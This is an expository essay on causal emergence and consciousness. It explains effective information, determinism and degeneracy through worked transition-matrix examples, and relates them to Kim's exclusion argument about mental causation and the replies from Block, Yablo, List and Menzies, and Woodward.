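# Causal emergence and consciousness: effective information, causal power and the causal role of conscious states

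## Levels of description, interventions and information

Causal emergence is the idea that a coarse description of a system can have more causal power than the most detailed description, even though the detailed description completely determines the coarse one. The neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi gave the idea a mathematical form in 2013. They were studying consciousness and wanted to know whether the brain events that matter for experience happen in single neurons, groups of neurons or whole regions. Researchers have since looked for causal emergence in gene networks, cellular automata and brain scans. The idea has also led to two philosophical claims. The first is that consciousness is itself a case of causal emergence, and the second is that causal emergence lets a pain or a decision make a real difference to what a body does. Both claims rely on a few concepts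 from information theory and the study of causation, which can be illustrated with examples small enough to check by hand.

### One system, two descriptions

Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, compares two answers to the question of what caused a thermostat to read 20°C. The first gives the state of every particle in the room, which in theory is enough to predict the reading. But that exact arrangement of particles was not necessary, since a vast number of others would have produced the same reading. The second answer is that the room was at 20°C. Had the temperature been different, the reading would have been different too.

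Hoel's other example is a neuron that fires when a signal arrives at its dendrites, the branches on which it receives input. The signal can determine that the neuron fires, but not which ions cross the membrane, because random thermal motion jostles them. The unnecessary detail is in the description of the effect here, whereas in the thermostat example it is in the description of the cause. Neither example proves that temperature or firing has causal power of its own, since a reductionist can accept both as good guidance about which explanation to give.

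The *microscale* is the most detailed description that an analyst uses in a given analysis. It need not be fundamental physics: in a study of neural circuits it may record only which neurons are on and which are off, and leave out the molecules. A *macroscale* is a description with fewer states or fewer elements, which the analyst obtains from the microscale. The usual way to obtain one is *coarse-graining*, which means treating several microstates as a single macrostate. (There is another way, black-boxing, which keeps a unit's inputs and outputs and leaves out its inner workings.)

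Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a report on Hoel's work, describes two groups of ten neurons, A and B. Each neuron in A connects to several in B and, when it fires, usually makes one of them fire, though which one is unpredictable. If six neurons in A fire, about six in B will fire, but we can't predict which ones. A microscale description of group A specifies whether each neuron is firing, so it has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 states. A coarse-graining that only counts the active neurons has eleven states, from 0 to 10.

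The list fixes the count, so the count cannot go from six to seven unless at least one neuron changes. Philosophers call this *supervenience*, meaning that there is no difference at the macroscale without a difference at the microscale. The list can change without changing the count, however, as when one neuron falls silent while another starts up. There are 210 different lists that give a count of six. This is an example of *multiple realisability*, the fact that many microstates can realise one macrostate. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi assume supervenience throughout. They posit no extra force or ingredient in the whole that is absent from the parts, so causal emergence is a more modest thesis than some older doctrines of emergence.

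Most coarse-grainings are useless. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, counting the one that leaves every state separate, and eight states in 4,140. A theory of macroscales therefore needs rules about which groupings to admit. Under the rules in the 2013 paper, which is reprinted in full in Hoel's doctoral thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016), an analyst can merge two on–off elements into one by calling the states 00, 01 and 10 "off" and the state 11 "on". The rules forbid grouping 00 with 01 and 10 with 11, because separating 01 from 10 requires knowing which element is which, and the macroscale is supposed to have lost that information.

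### Transition matrices

To compare scales one needs a complete statement of how the system behaves at each. For systems that move in steps through a limited number of states, a *transition matrix* does the job. It is a table with a row for every present state and a column for every next state, and each cell holds the probability of going from the one to the other. Here is an invented matrix for a neuron with two states:

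| Present state | Next: quiet | Next: firing |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Firing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each row adds up to 1, because something has to happen next. The columns need not.

Now suppose that a finer instrument shows two kinds of firing, A and B, which differ in their ions. A quiet neuron stays quiet with probability 0.9 and goes to A or B with probability 0.05 each. From either A or B, it goes to quiet with probability 0.5 and to A or B with probability 0.25 each. These three states form the microscale. To coarse-grain A and B into "firing", the analyst adds their columns, since entering either one counts as firing, and averages their rows. This gives the two-state table above.

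Averaging the rows for A and B introduces no error here because they are identical. If A instead always led to quiet and B always led to more firing, the average would still be 0.5, but that would be the wrong probability for both states, and forecasts from the two-state table would go wrong whenever A and B occurred unequally often. A coarse-graining is *dynamically consistent* if running the macroscale forward gives the same result as running the microscale forward and then grouping the states. Hoel checks every candidate macroscale for this and discards the ones that fail.

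### Observing and intervening

A thermostat disconnected from the heating only measures temperature. If it reads 20°C, that is good evidence that the room is at 20°C, but pushing the needle to 20 by hand neither changes the room's temperature nor provides evidence about it. Either the reading or the temperature can be inferred from the other, but only the temperature causes the reading.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl built this contrast into the mathematics of causation. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes three levels in Pearl's scheme. Association concerns which variables go together. Intervention concerns what happens when an experimenter sets a variable, and Pearl writes do(x) for setting it to x. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if circumstances had been different. In the thermostat example,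 the probability that the room is at 20°C given a reading of 20 is close to 1, while the probability given do(reading = 20) is the same as it was before anyone moved the needle.

Causal emergence theory applies the do-operator to whole states of a system. The analyst imagines putting the system into each of its states in turn and notes what follows. To intervene on a macrostate, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi put the system into each of the macrostate's microstates equally often and average the effects, which gives the averaged rows above.

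Interventions also change how often each state is observed. Without intervention, the two-state neuron above fires on one step in six, so an observer would see the quiet state five times for every firing. An analyst who intervenes can set the neuron to each state equally often. Hoel gives the extreme case of a unit that copies its own state from one step to the next. If it starts at 1 it stays at 1, so watching it cannot show whether being at 1 now depends on having been at 1 a moment ago. To find out, the analyst has to set it to 0. The probabilities with which the analyst imagines setting the states are the *intervention distribution*. Hoel and colleagues make them equal, and critics have objected to that choice.

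Pearl's tools are also hard to apply to brains, because neurons excite each other in loops and the usual causal graphs do not allow loops. Yuan and colleagues point out that a transition matrix avoids this problem. Treating the same neuron at two successive moments as two variables turns the loop into a chain that runs forward in time.

### Entropy and mutual information

How much difference does setting one thing make to another? The theories of causal emergence answer in bits. The *entropy* of a variable measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks. With p for the probability of each possible value, it is

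$$H = \sum p \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has only about 0.08 bits, because its outcome is almost certain.

*Mutual information* measures how much two variables reveal about each other. One adds their separate entropies and subtracts the entropy of the pair:

$$MI(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) - H(AB)$$

Take a fair coin and a machine that writes down how it landed, but makes a mistake one time in ten. The coin has 1 bit of entropy. So does the record, which shows heads half the time. The pair has four possible outcomes: both heads (0.45), both tails (0.45) and the two kinds of mismatch (0.05 each), which makes 1.47 bits. The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits. A mistake in every tenth record thus costs almost half of the information, because a reader cannot tell which records are wrong.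 Other machines give other values:

| What the machine writes | Entropy of record | Entropy of pair | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the true result | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The wrong result 1 time in 10 | 1 | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Always the wrong result | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heads or tails at random | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Always heads | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The machine that always records the wrong result is as informative as the one that always records the right result, because a reader can reverse what it writes. The last two rows are both zero, for different reasons. When the machine writes at random, noise destroys the connection between the toss and the record. When it always writes "heads", there is no noise, but both results of the toss produce the same record, so a reader can't tell which one occurred. Both problems lower measures of causal power, and a coarse-graining can raise a system's score by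 reducing either.

Mutual information depends on the coin as well as on the machine. If the faultless machine reads a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100, the mutual information drops to 0.08 bits, although the machine works exactly as before. This is why the choice of intervention distribution matters so much. Mutual information is also symmetric, meaning that the coin carries as much information about the record as the record does about the coin, so it can't show which affects the other. Intervening shows the direction, because turning the coin over before the machine reads it changes the record, while altering the record doesn't change the coin.

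### Conscious states and their scale

A conscious state is a state there is something it is like to be in, such as seeing blue or having a toothache. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, introduces consciousness as what goes away each night in dreamless sleep and comes back in the morning. Yet Tononi (2005) notes in *Consciousness, information integration, and the brain* that cortical neurons fire almost as much on average in deep sleep as in waking life. Something about how their activity is organised must therefore differ, and describing that organisation requires deciding what the units are.

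Neuroscientists can describe the brain at many levels. Electrodes can follow one cell, electrodes on the scalp pick up the summed activity of very many cells, and brain scanners compare regions. In his thesis, Hoel lists cortical areas, columns, minicolumns (small vertical groups of cells), single neurons, synapses and ion channels, and asks whether all of these levels are equally important. The choice of level can change the findings. Some researchers have found codes in which the exact timing of single electrical pulses carries information. Others have found so much noise in the cortex of living rats that only bursts of pulses seem robust enough to carry a signal.

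Experience has a characteristic pace. Tononi cites evidence that a sensory experience takes 100 to 200 milliseconds to form fully, and that a single conscious moment lasts no longer than two or three seconds. Nobody can speed up their experience to follow a film played a hundred times too fast. These limits do not show how finely one must divide the brain to describe what produces an experience, since a slow process can have very fast parts.

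Tononi had a separate argument about the grain of brain events, based on their effects. If one stimulated half of the brain in many different ways and looked at the other half a tenth of a millisecond later, no stimulation would have had any effect yet. After about 100 milliseconds, different stimulations would have had time to produce different results, and after much longer the brain would have settled into activity that no longer depended on them. He argued similarly about space. A minicolumn whose cells fire together may have a marked effect on the rest of the brain, while scattered single cells have little effect and whole areas would be far too coarse. Simulations gave the argument about time some support. In a model with nine visual areas, neurons in different areas needed at least 80 milliseconds to arrive at a specific joint pattern. The argument about minicolumns was a conjecture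 and remained one in 2017, when Albantakis told Quanta Magazine that the scale of greatest causal power might be that of microcolumns of around 100 neurons.

### Where the programme came from

Tononi wanted a way to measure how conscious a system is. His 2005 review traces the theory back to *Information measures for conscious experience* (2001) and, for the method of measurement, cites a 2003 paper he wrote with Olaf Sporns. Hoel and colleagues credit the 2003 paper for *effective information*, which measures in bits how much the state a system is put into affects its future. To apply it, Tononi and Sporns divided a system into two halves, replaced one with random noise and measured the response of the other. From this they built *integrated information* (Φ), which in its current form measures how much of a system's causal power over itself disappears when the system is cut into parts. In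 Tononi's theory, Φ is the amount of consciousness a system has.

The value of Φ depends on what one treats as an element and how long a time step one uses. Tononi noted this in 2004 and expected Φ to peak at a particular scale, but according to Hoel's thesis, nobody had yet calculated it at more than one scale of the same system. Hoel joined Tononi's laboratory in Madison, Wisconsin, in 2010, and Tononi gave him the problem of how information relates to scale. Quanta Magazine first credited the group with inventing effective information, then printed a correction stating that Tononi, Hoel and Albantakis had formalised the measure but not devised it.

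*Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2013, uses effective information and leaves Φ for a second paper. It shows that in some small systems effective information is higher at a macroscale than at the microscale on which that macroscale supervenes. The result is directed against a philosophical argument, taken chiefly from Jaegwon Kim, that the microscale already accounts for all causation and leaves no causal role for anything above it. Effective information is simpler than Φ, and using it to measure causal power does not require any of Tononi's other ideas about consciousness. A reader can therefore reject Tononi's theory and still accept the 2013 result, or accept the theory and reject the result.

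## The exclusion argument against higher-level causes

Kim's argument applies to ordinary cases. If someone keeps a hand in ice water until the pain is too much and then pulls it out, almost anyone would say that the pain caused the movement. Kim held that people who accept some widely shared views about the physical world can say this only if the pain is itself a brain state.

### The argument, premise by premise

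Kim (2006) develops the argument in *Emergence*, with pain as the main example. The second and third premises below follow the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003).

1. *Supervenience.* The pain depends on some neural state, N, and anyone who is in N is in pain.
2. *Completeness.* Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. *No overdetermination.* Physical effects do not systematically have two sufficient causes.
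4. *Distinctness.* The pain is not identical to N or to any other physical state.

The movement of the hand is a physical effect, so it has a sufficient physical cause, and N is the obvious candidate. If the pain is also a cause, the movement has two sufficient causes, as does every other action caused by pain. The third premise rules this out, so the pain does not cause the movement. Philosophers call this last step the *exclusion principle*: if N is enough to cause the movement, then a distinct state that supervenes on N does not cause it.

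The conclusion is a form of *epiphenomenalism*, the doctrine that physical events cause mental states but mental states have no physical effects. *Making Sense of Emergence* (Kim, 1999) quotes the British philosopher Samuel Alexander, who dismissed the doctrine by comparing an epiphenomenon to a nobleman who lives off the work of his inferiors and "undoubtedly would in time be abolished".

Kim defends supervenience by arguing that if the same neural state came with pain on Monday and without it on Tuesday, there would be no reason to say that the pain arose from that state. The usual support for Completeness is that physicists and physiologists have traced the causes of a great many physical events and never needed a separate mental one, which is evidence but not proof. Completeness allows mental causes that work alongside sufficient physical ones, so Kim needs the third premise. The case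 for that premise is that otherwise two independent processes, one physical and one mental, would have to cause the same movement every time anyone acted.

Kim rejects two ways of escaping the argument. The first puts the pain in the middle of a chain, so that N causes the pain and the pain moves the hand. Kim replies that N does not cause the pain in the way that a spark causes a fire, and that the pain could affect the hand only through the nerves and muscles. The second holds that pains cause only other mental states, such as a dread of the bucket. But the dread has its own neural basis, and whenever that neural state is present the dread is too, whatever came before. The pain can therefore cause the dread only by causing the neural state, just as people who want to stop a pain take ibuprofen to change its neural basis. This influence of a higher-level state on a lower-level one is *downward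 causation*, and Kim argues that mental states can't cause anything without it.

That leaves the fourth premise. Kim's solution is to define a property by its causal role and then find what fills that role, as geneticists did when they identified DNA as what passes traits from parents to offspring. Suppose being in pain means being in a state that injury typically causes and that typically causes avoidance. If N fits this description, then this particular pain is N and has all of N's causal powers. But an octopus in pain is presumably in a quite different physical state, so octopus pain and human pain would be different properties that share a name. Kim also doubted that any such definition captures how pain feels. He holds in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005) that the similarities and differences between felt qualities do show up in behaviour and so can be reduced, which preserves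 part of their causal role. The rest of the feeling remains outside the physical account, and it is the part that makes consciousness hard to explain.

### Whether causal power drains away

The argument applies to more than minds. The state of a cell supervenes on its chemistry, and the chemistry supervenes on atomic physics, so the same reasoning seems to take causal power away from every level except the lowest. Physicists do not know whether there is a lowest level. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, points out that if matter divides without end, with new properties at each level, then every supposed cause is excluded by one at a lower level, and nothing causes anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer who argues that the company owes no damages because physics has not settled whether cancer ever causes death. Nobody should accept that defence, and Block concludes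 that the exclusion principle is false. He suspects that the principle appeals to people because they picture causation as a fixed amount of work to be shared out. If there are causal laws at several levels, the causes at those levels do not divide a fixed amount of work between them.

Kim's answer relies on properties that consist in having certain parts in a certain arrangement. When a vase with a mass of one kilogram falls on a pavement, its mass gives it effects that no part could have, because no part has that mass. Kim accepts such powers but says they can't drain away, because the property is identical to the arrangement of parts, just as water can't lose its causal powers to H<sub>2</sub>O if water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Kim (2003), in *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation*, responds to Block at length and revises the argument.

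Block's objection to this answer is that one property can have several compositions. Diamond is crystalline and glass is not, but both are rigid, and rigid objects obey the same law of angular momentum. Temperature has one basis in a gas and another in a solid. Kim's standard response is to split such a property into several, one for each composition, and Block asks what justifies the split when the same law covers them all. The objection matters for causal emergence because macrostates usually have many compositions. In the example of two groups of ten neurons, it would be odd to split "six neurons firing" into 210 properties, one for each possible set of six, when each set leads to about six neurons firing in the next group.

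### Weak and strong emergence

Some emergentists answer Kim by rejecting Completeness. O'Connor (2020), in *Emergent Properties*, describes emergence in general as combining dependence and autonomy. A tornado depends on the air and dust that compose it, but we can understand tornadoes well without knowing any particle physics. Philosophers disagree about what the dependence and autonomy consist of, and Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, finds "a bewildering variety" of proposals.

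In *strong emergence*, the whole has powers, or obeys laws, that are not determined by its parts and the laws governing them elsewhere. C. D. Broad thought in 1925 that silver chloride was an example. Silver and chlorine always produce it when they combine in the right way, so its properties supervene on theirs, but Broad believed nobody could deduce those properties from complete knowledge of silver and chlorine separately or in other compounds. Later physics and chemistry showed Broad and other emergentists were wrong about such cases. Kim thought the emergentists were probably right about the felt qualities of experience, which nobody knows how to predict from neurophysiology alone.

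A strongly emergent pain could move a hand without overdetermination, but only if neurons behaved differently from how their physical causes alone would make them behave. Defenders of this view point to chemistry, to gaps in physical explanation or to the experience of acting. Physiological evidence counts against them, since no one has found a neuron whose firing needed such a cause.

In *weak emergence*, the parts and their laws determine everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the novelty of the higher level as a matter of unpredictability. Others, including Wilson, define the relation between levels by causal powers, so that the pain has some of N's powers but not all of them. When someone steps on your toe, both the person and the person's foot hurt you, and neither excludes the other as a cause, because the foot is part of the person. Similarly, the pain and N could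 both cause the same movement. But on this view the pain has fewer powers than N, whereas Hoel and his colleagues hold that a macroscale can have more. They also posit no new forces, so their view does not fit easily into either kind of emergence.

### Replies that keep physics complete

Three well-known replies accept supervenience, Completeness and the distinctness of pain from N, and reject the exclusion principle.

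Stephen Yablo's 1992 reply uses the example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck only at red things. She pecks at a scarlet target. As The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) explains, Yablo holds that the target's being red caused the peck and its being scarlet did not, because Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red. A cause should be *proportional* to its effect, including what the effect depended on and leaving out the rest. The hand would have come out of the water even if a slightly different neural state had underlain the same pain, so the pain is proportional to the movement and N is not. On Yablo's view, the pain and N don't compete as causes, because N is a way of being in pain, just as scarlet is a way of being red (in the jargon, a *determinate* of the *determinable* red).

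Critics doubt that brain states are related to pains as scarlet is to red. Worley (1997), in *Determination and mental causation*, argues that two common accounts of the mental do not support the comparison. The objections in *Crimson brain, red mind* concern the logic of determinates. For example, a patch can't be scarlet and crimson all over at once, but two of the neural states that can underlie pain could seemingly occur together. Kim could give a more general answer. He allows that a single cause may have both a higher-level and a lower-level description, and that the higher-level one may give the better explanation. On this view, "red" is a better description than "scarlet", and "pain" than "N", but there is only one cause, which is physical.

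List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, change the account of causation instead. They treat a cause as a difference-maker, meaning that the effect occurs when the cause is present and would not have occurred if the cause had been absent. The pain passes both parts of this test. N passes the first but may fail the second, because if N had been absent, a neighbouring neural state might well have produced the same pain and the same movement. In that case the pain is the difference-maker and N is excluded, which reverses Kim's result. But if the slightest change to N would have left the hand in the water, N makes the difference and the pain does not. List and Menzies conclude that the exclusion principle is true of some systems and false of others, and they work out the conditions for each. They deny Kim's claim that his conclusion is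 the same whether causation means sufficiency or counterfactual dependence.

A defender of Kim can answer that making a difference is too weak a notion of causing, and that a real cause has to bring its effect about. *Nonreductive physicalism or emergent dualism*, which defends the exclusion argument, finds that the argument depends on a metaphysics of causal powers that Kim's official statements leave out. But if removing an obstacle doesn't count as bringing something about, this stronger notion implies that neurons don't bring about hand movements either. A nerve signal makes a muscle contract partly by releasing calcium, which shifts a protein that was blocking the contraction. List and Menzies, in turn, need another physical cause to satisfy Completeness if N is not the difference-making cause of the movement. The natural candidate is a broader physical state that covers N and its neighbours,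 which looks very much like a coarse-graining of N.

James Woodward's account of causation relies on interventions. Roughly, one thing causes another if some possible manipulation of the first would change the second while other relevant factors are held fixed. Woodward (2008), in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*, applies this account to the exclusion argument. If N must be held fixed, the account seems to favour Kim, because the pain supervenes on N. Nobody can then change the pain while holding N fixed, so the pain causes nothing. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that the demand to hold N fixed is a mistake. It makes sense to hold a separate cause fixed, as when a drug trial controls for age, but N is not separate from the pain. Any intervention on the pain is also an intervention on its basis, and if such interventions reliably change whether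 the hand moves, the pain is a cause. Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, defends this treatment as an alternative to that of List and Menzies.

The reply removes an unreasonable demand, but it doesn't give much evidence that the pain does anything. If pain were epiphenomenal and merely accompanied N, every manipulation that changed the pain would still change N, and the hand would move in the same cases. No experiment on pains and hands could distinguish this possibility from Woodward's, so the choice depends on what one thinks causation is.

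### What a quantitative theory would have to show

Yablo, List and Menzies all rely on judgements about what would have happened otherwise. Whether N made a difference depends on whether its nearest alternative is another state of pain or a state without pain, and people can disagree about that. A theory that scored each scale from the same transition matrix could settle such cases by calculation, but only if the score depended on the system and not on the analyst's choices, such as how often to assume each state occurs. Otherwise people could disagree about those choices instead.

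To answer Kim's exclusion argument, effective information would have to measure causation, and the macroscale would have to score higher than the microscale in some systems, as Hoel and his colleagues say it does. If the two scales only scored equally, Kim could grant that a summary sometimes does as well as the details. If effective information measured only how efficiently a description predicts or explains, he could accept every result, because he already allows higher-level explanations of physical causes.

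Conscious states raise a further difficulty. The number of neurons firing in a group is a physical property of that group, and Kim never denied that such properties have causal power. If the number turned out to have more causal power than the list of which neurons are firing, this would help identify the physical state that moves the hand out of the water. Showing that the pain also has a causal role would require a reason to think that the pain is that state, or is related to it closely enough to share its effects.

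## Effective information and the first examples of causal emergence

In 2013, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi used effective information (EI) to compare a macroscale with its microscale. EI is the mutual information between a system's states and the states that follow them when an analyst sets the system into each state equally often. It can be calculated from the transition matrix alone.

### Computing effective information

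In the earlier transition matrix for the two-state neuron, the row for quiet is 0.9 and 0.1, and the row for firing is 0.5 and 0.5. The analyst sets the neuron to each state half of the time. The next state is then quiet with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5, and firing with probability 0.3. These probabilities have an entropy of 0.88 bits. Given the state the analyst chose, the entropy is 0.47 bits after quiet and 1 bit after firing, or 0.73 bits on average. EI is the difference, 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15 bits.

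For a system with n states, let P<sub>i</sub> be row i of the transition matrix and P̄ the average of all the rows. Then

$$EI = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(P_i)$$

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*, write the same quantity as an average over the rows. With p<sub>ij</sub> for the probability of going from state i to state j, and p̄<sub>j</sub> for the average of column j, row i contributes

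$$d_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{\bar p_j}$$

and EI is the mean of these contributions. Each d<sub>i</sub> is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between row i and the average row, which measures how much the two differ. It is 0.17 bits for the quiet state and 0.13 for the firing state, and their average is again 0.15. If a row is identical to the average row, putting the system into that state makes no difference to what happens next, so the state adds nothing to EI.

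The equal probabilities are meant to separate what a state does from how often it occurs. Hoel (2017), in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, compares them to the random assignment of patients in a drug trial, and points out that how often people use a light switch does not affect whether it controls the bulb.

At a macroscale, the analyst sets each macrostate equally often, again dividing its share evenly among its microstates. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) still defines macro interventions this way. The rule can raise EI even in the neuron, from 0.125 bits at the three-state microscale, where two kinds of firing have the same effects, to 0.147 bits at the two-state macroscale. Setting the three microstates equally often makes the neuron fire two times in three, whereas setting the two macrostates equally often makes it fire half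 of the time. The neuron behaves the same way in both cases, so the change in weights produces the whole gain of 0.02 bits. Hoel and colleagues define causal emergence as the EI of the macroscale minus the EI of the microscale, when this difference is positive.

### Determinism and degeneracy

The largest EI that a system with n states can have is log<sub>2</sub> n bits. Dividing EI by this maximum gives the system's *effectiveness*, a number from 0 to 1, which depends on two things:

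$$\text{determinism} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(P_i)}{\log_2 n} \qquad \text{degeneracy} = 1 - \frac{H(\bar P)}{\log_2 n}$$

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor, and 0 if every state can lead to all the others and to itself with equal probability. Degeneracy is 0 if all the states turn up equally often as effects, and 1 if every state leads to the same one. Subtracting degeneracy from determinism cancels the two 1s and leaves EI divided by log<sub>2</sub> n. Therefore

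$$EI = (\text{determinism} - \text{degeneracy}) \times \log_2 n = \text{effectiveness} \times \log_2 n$$

Hoel illustrates this with three systems of four states each, for which the maximum effective information is 2 bits. In the first, each state leads to a different state with certainty. In the second, two states lead to each of the first three states with probability 1/3, and the other two always lead to the fourth. In the third, every state leads to each of the four with probability 1/4. The table adds a system in which every state leads to the same state.

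| System of four states | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effectiveness | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state leads to a different one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Two states are random, two lead to the fourth | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Every state leads to all four equally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every state leads to the same one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two systems correspond to the machine that wrote heads or tails at random and the machine that always wrote heads. Nothing an analyst does to either system affects its future.

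EI also depends on the number of states. A light switch with two positions that controls a bulb perfectly has an EI of 1 bit. A dial with 256 positions, each of which sets a different brightness, has an EI of 8 bits. Both have an effectiveness of 1. Hoel regards the higher score as correct because the dial gives finer control. But this dependence also gives every microscale an advantage, because it has more states than its macroscales. A macroscale can have higher EI only if its effectiveness is high enough to make up for having fewer states.

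Researchers still use determinism and degeneracy, including in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), although Hoel has since replaced EI itself with a different score.

### Eight states and two

The standard example of causal emergence is a system with eight states. If the system is in one of the first seven, it goes next to any of those seven, including its current state, with probability 1/7 each. If it is in the eighth, it stays there.

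The first seven rows of the matrix each have an entropy of log<sub>2</sub> 7 = 2.81 bits, and the last row has none, so the average is (7/8) log<sub>2</sub> 7 = 2.46 bits. If the analyst sets all eight states equally often, all eight also turn up equally often afterwards, which gives an entropy of 3 bits. The EI of the microscale is therefore

$$EI = 3 - \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2 7 \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}$$

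Hoel's paper gives 0.55, which reflects a small rounding error. Degeneracy is zero and determinism is only 0.18, so the low score is due entirely to noise.

Suppose the first seven states form one macrostate and the eighth forms the other. The system never passes between the two, so each macrostate leads to itself with certainty. Determinism and effectiveness are both 1, and EI is 1 bit, 0.46 bits more than at the microscale. Hoel and colleagues divide this gain into two parts. The rise in effectiveness from 0.18 to 1 adds 0.82 bits, and the reduction from eight states to two subtracts 0.36 bits.

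The macroscale leaves out which of the seven states the system is in, but that has no effect on what happens next, which depends only on whether the system is in the eighth state. At the microscale, the analyst puts it there one time in eight, so whether it is there has an entropy of 0.54 bits. At the macroscale, the analyst puts it there half of the time, which raises the entropy to 1 bit. Critics therefore object that the gain comes from normalisation and that grouping the states has not created any causal power.

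The gap in EI widens as the random group grows. With 1,000 states, 999 of which move at random among themselves, the EI of the microscale is about 0.01 bits, while the macroscale still has 1 bit. A macroscale with m states can gain at most log<sub>2</sub> m bits over its microscale.

The seven states need not be identical. Hoel gives a version in which each has different probabilities of moving to the others, though none ever leads to the eighth. The EI of the microscale rises to 0.81 bits, while the two-state macroscale still has 1 bit. About a quarter of a bit of the microscale's EI concerns movements within the group of seven, and the macroscale has the higher EI even though it loses this information.

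Causal emergence does not require noise. Suppose that in a system of four states, the first three all lead to the first, and the fourth leads to itself. Every state has a single successor, so determinism is 1, but degeneracy is 0.59 and EI is 0.81 bits. Grouping the first three states into one gives a macroscale with no degeneracy and an EI of 1 bit.

### Logic gates and simulated neurons

Balduzzi (2011) compared coarse-grainings with a measure of this kind before Hoel and colleagues did. *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* examines the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. A small pattern called a glider travels diagonally across this grid. Balduzzi took a glider's final position and calculated how much information it gave about various patches of the grid twenty steps earlier. The score was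 highest for the patch the glider had passed through. A patch of nine cells has 512 states, but seen from far enough away they reduce to five: the four phases of a glider, and everything else. However, Balduzzi's definition of emergence relied on a second measure, of how much more information a whole generates than its parts.

The 2013 paper uses small networks whose elements are each on or off. Levin and Adams (2016), in *Mathematics and modeling*, reprint it with its supporting calculations. The main results, in bits, are these:

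| Network | EI, microscale | EI, macroscale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six AND gates without noise | 2.43 | 3 | +0.57 |
| Four AND gates with noise | 1.15 | 1.55 | +0.40 |
| Two elements that respond to bursts | 1.38 | 2 | +0.62 |
| Nine simulated neurons | 0.59 | 3.51 | +2.92 |
| An XOR circuit made of nine gates | 7.43 | 2 | −5.43 |

An AND gate turns on if and only if both of its inputs were on a moment earlier. The six gates form three pairs in a ring. Both gates in a pair take their inputs from the previous pair, so they always do the same thing. If an analyst sets all 64 states of the network equally often, each pair turns on one time in four, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Without noise, EI is the entropy of the effects, so the three pairs give 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 bits. At the macroscale, a pair counts as "on" if both of its gates are on and as "off" otherwise. Each pair then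 copies the state of the previous pair, and EI is 3 bits.

The four noisy gates form two pairs, each of which feeds the other. The published numbers match a gate that always turns on when both inputs are on and turns on by mistake 30% of the time otherwise. The macroscale counts a pair as on only if both gates are on, and both make the mistake together 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Effectiveness rises from 0.29 at the microscale to 0.78 at the macroscale, and the reduction in noise accounts for 91% of that rise. The macroscale is also better for inferring the past. If both pairs are off now, both must have been off a moment ago, because a pair that is on always turns the other on. The current macrostate therefore gives the full 2 bits about the previous one. The microstate in which only the last of the four gates is on gives 0.83 bits about the previous microstate.

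The third network shows that grouping moments in time can have the same effect as grouping elements. Its two elements respond to a burst of two pulses with a burst of their own. Over a single time step EI is only 0.16 bits, because one pulse is not enough to tell whether a burst is under way. The fair comparison with the macroscale is EI over two steps, which is 1.38 bits. If each pair of steps is treated as one, and only two successive pulses count as "on", each element copies the other perfectly and EI rises to 2 bits.

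The nine simulated neurons combine both kinds of grouping. They form three groups of three, fire spontaneously with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, and become more likely to fire after a burst from another group. If a whole group is silent for two steps, it stays silent unless a burst arrives. The macroscale gives each group three states, which Hoel and colleagues compare to the inhibited, receptive and bursting states of a cortical minicolumn. This network is closer to a brain than the others, since its elements differ from one another and are connected within each group. It is also the hardest to check, because it has 2<sup>18</sup> = 262,144 microstates over two time steps, and even four on–off elements require 180 calculations of EI. Hoel and colleagues could not search every grouping, so they assumed from their smaller examples that this macroscale was the best.

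The XOR circuit has more effective information at the microscale than at the macroscale. An XOR gate turns on if exactly one of its two inputs is on, and engineers can build one from nine simpler gates. These gates have no noise and little degeneracy, with an effectiveness of 0.83, so describing the whole circuit as a single gate can raise effectiveness only a little, while removing many states. Hoel and colleagues call this *causal reduction*. Their method can therefore favour either scale, although they built the other networks to show a gain, and the results do not indicate how common gains are in nature.

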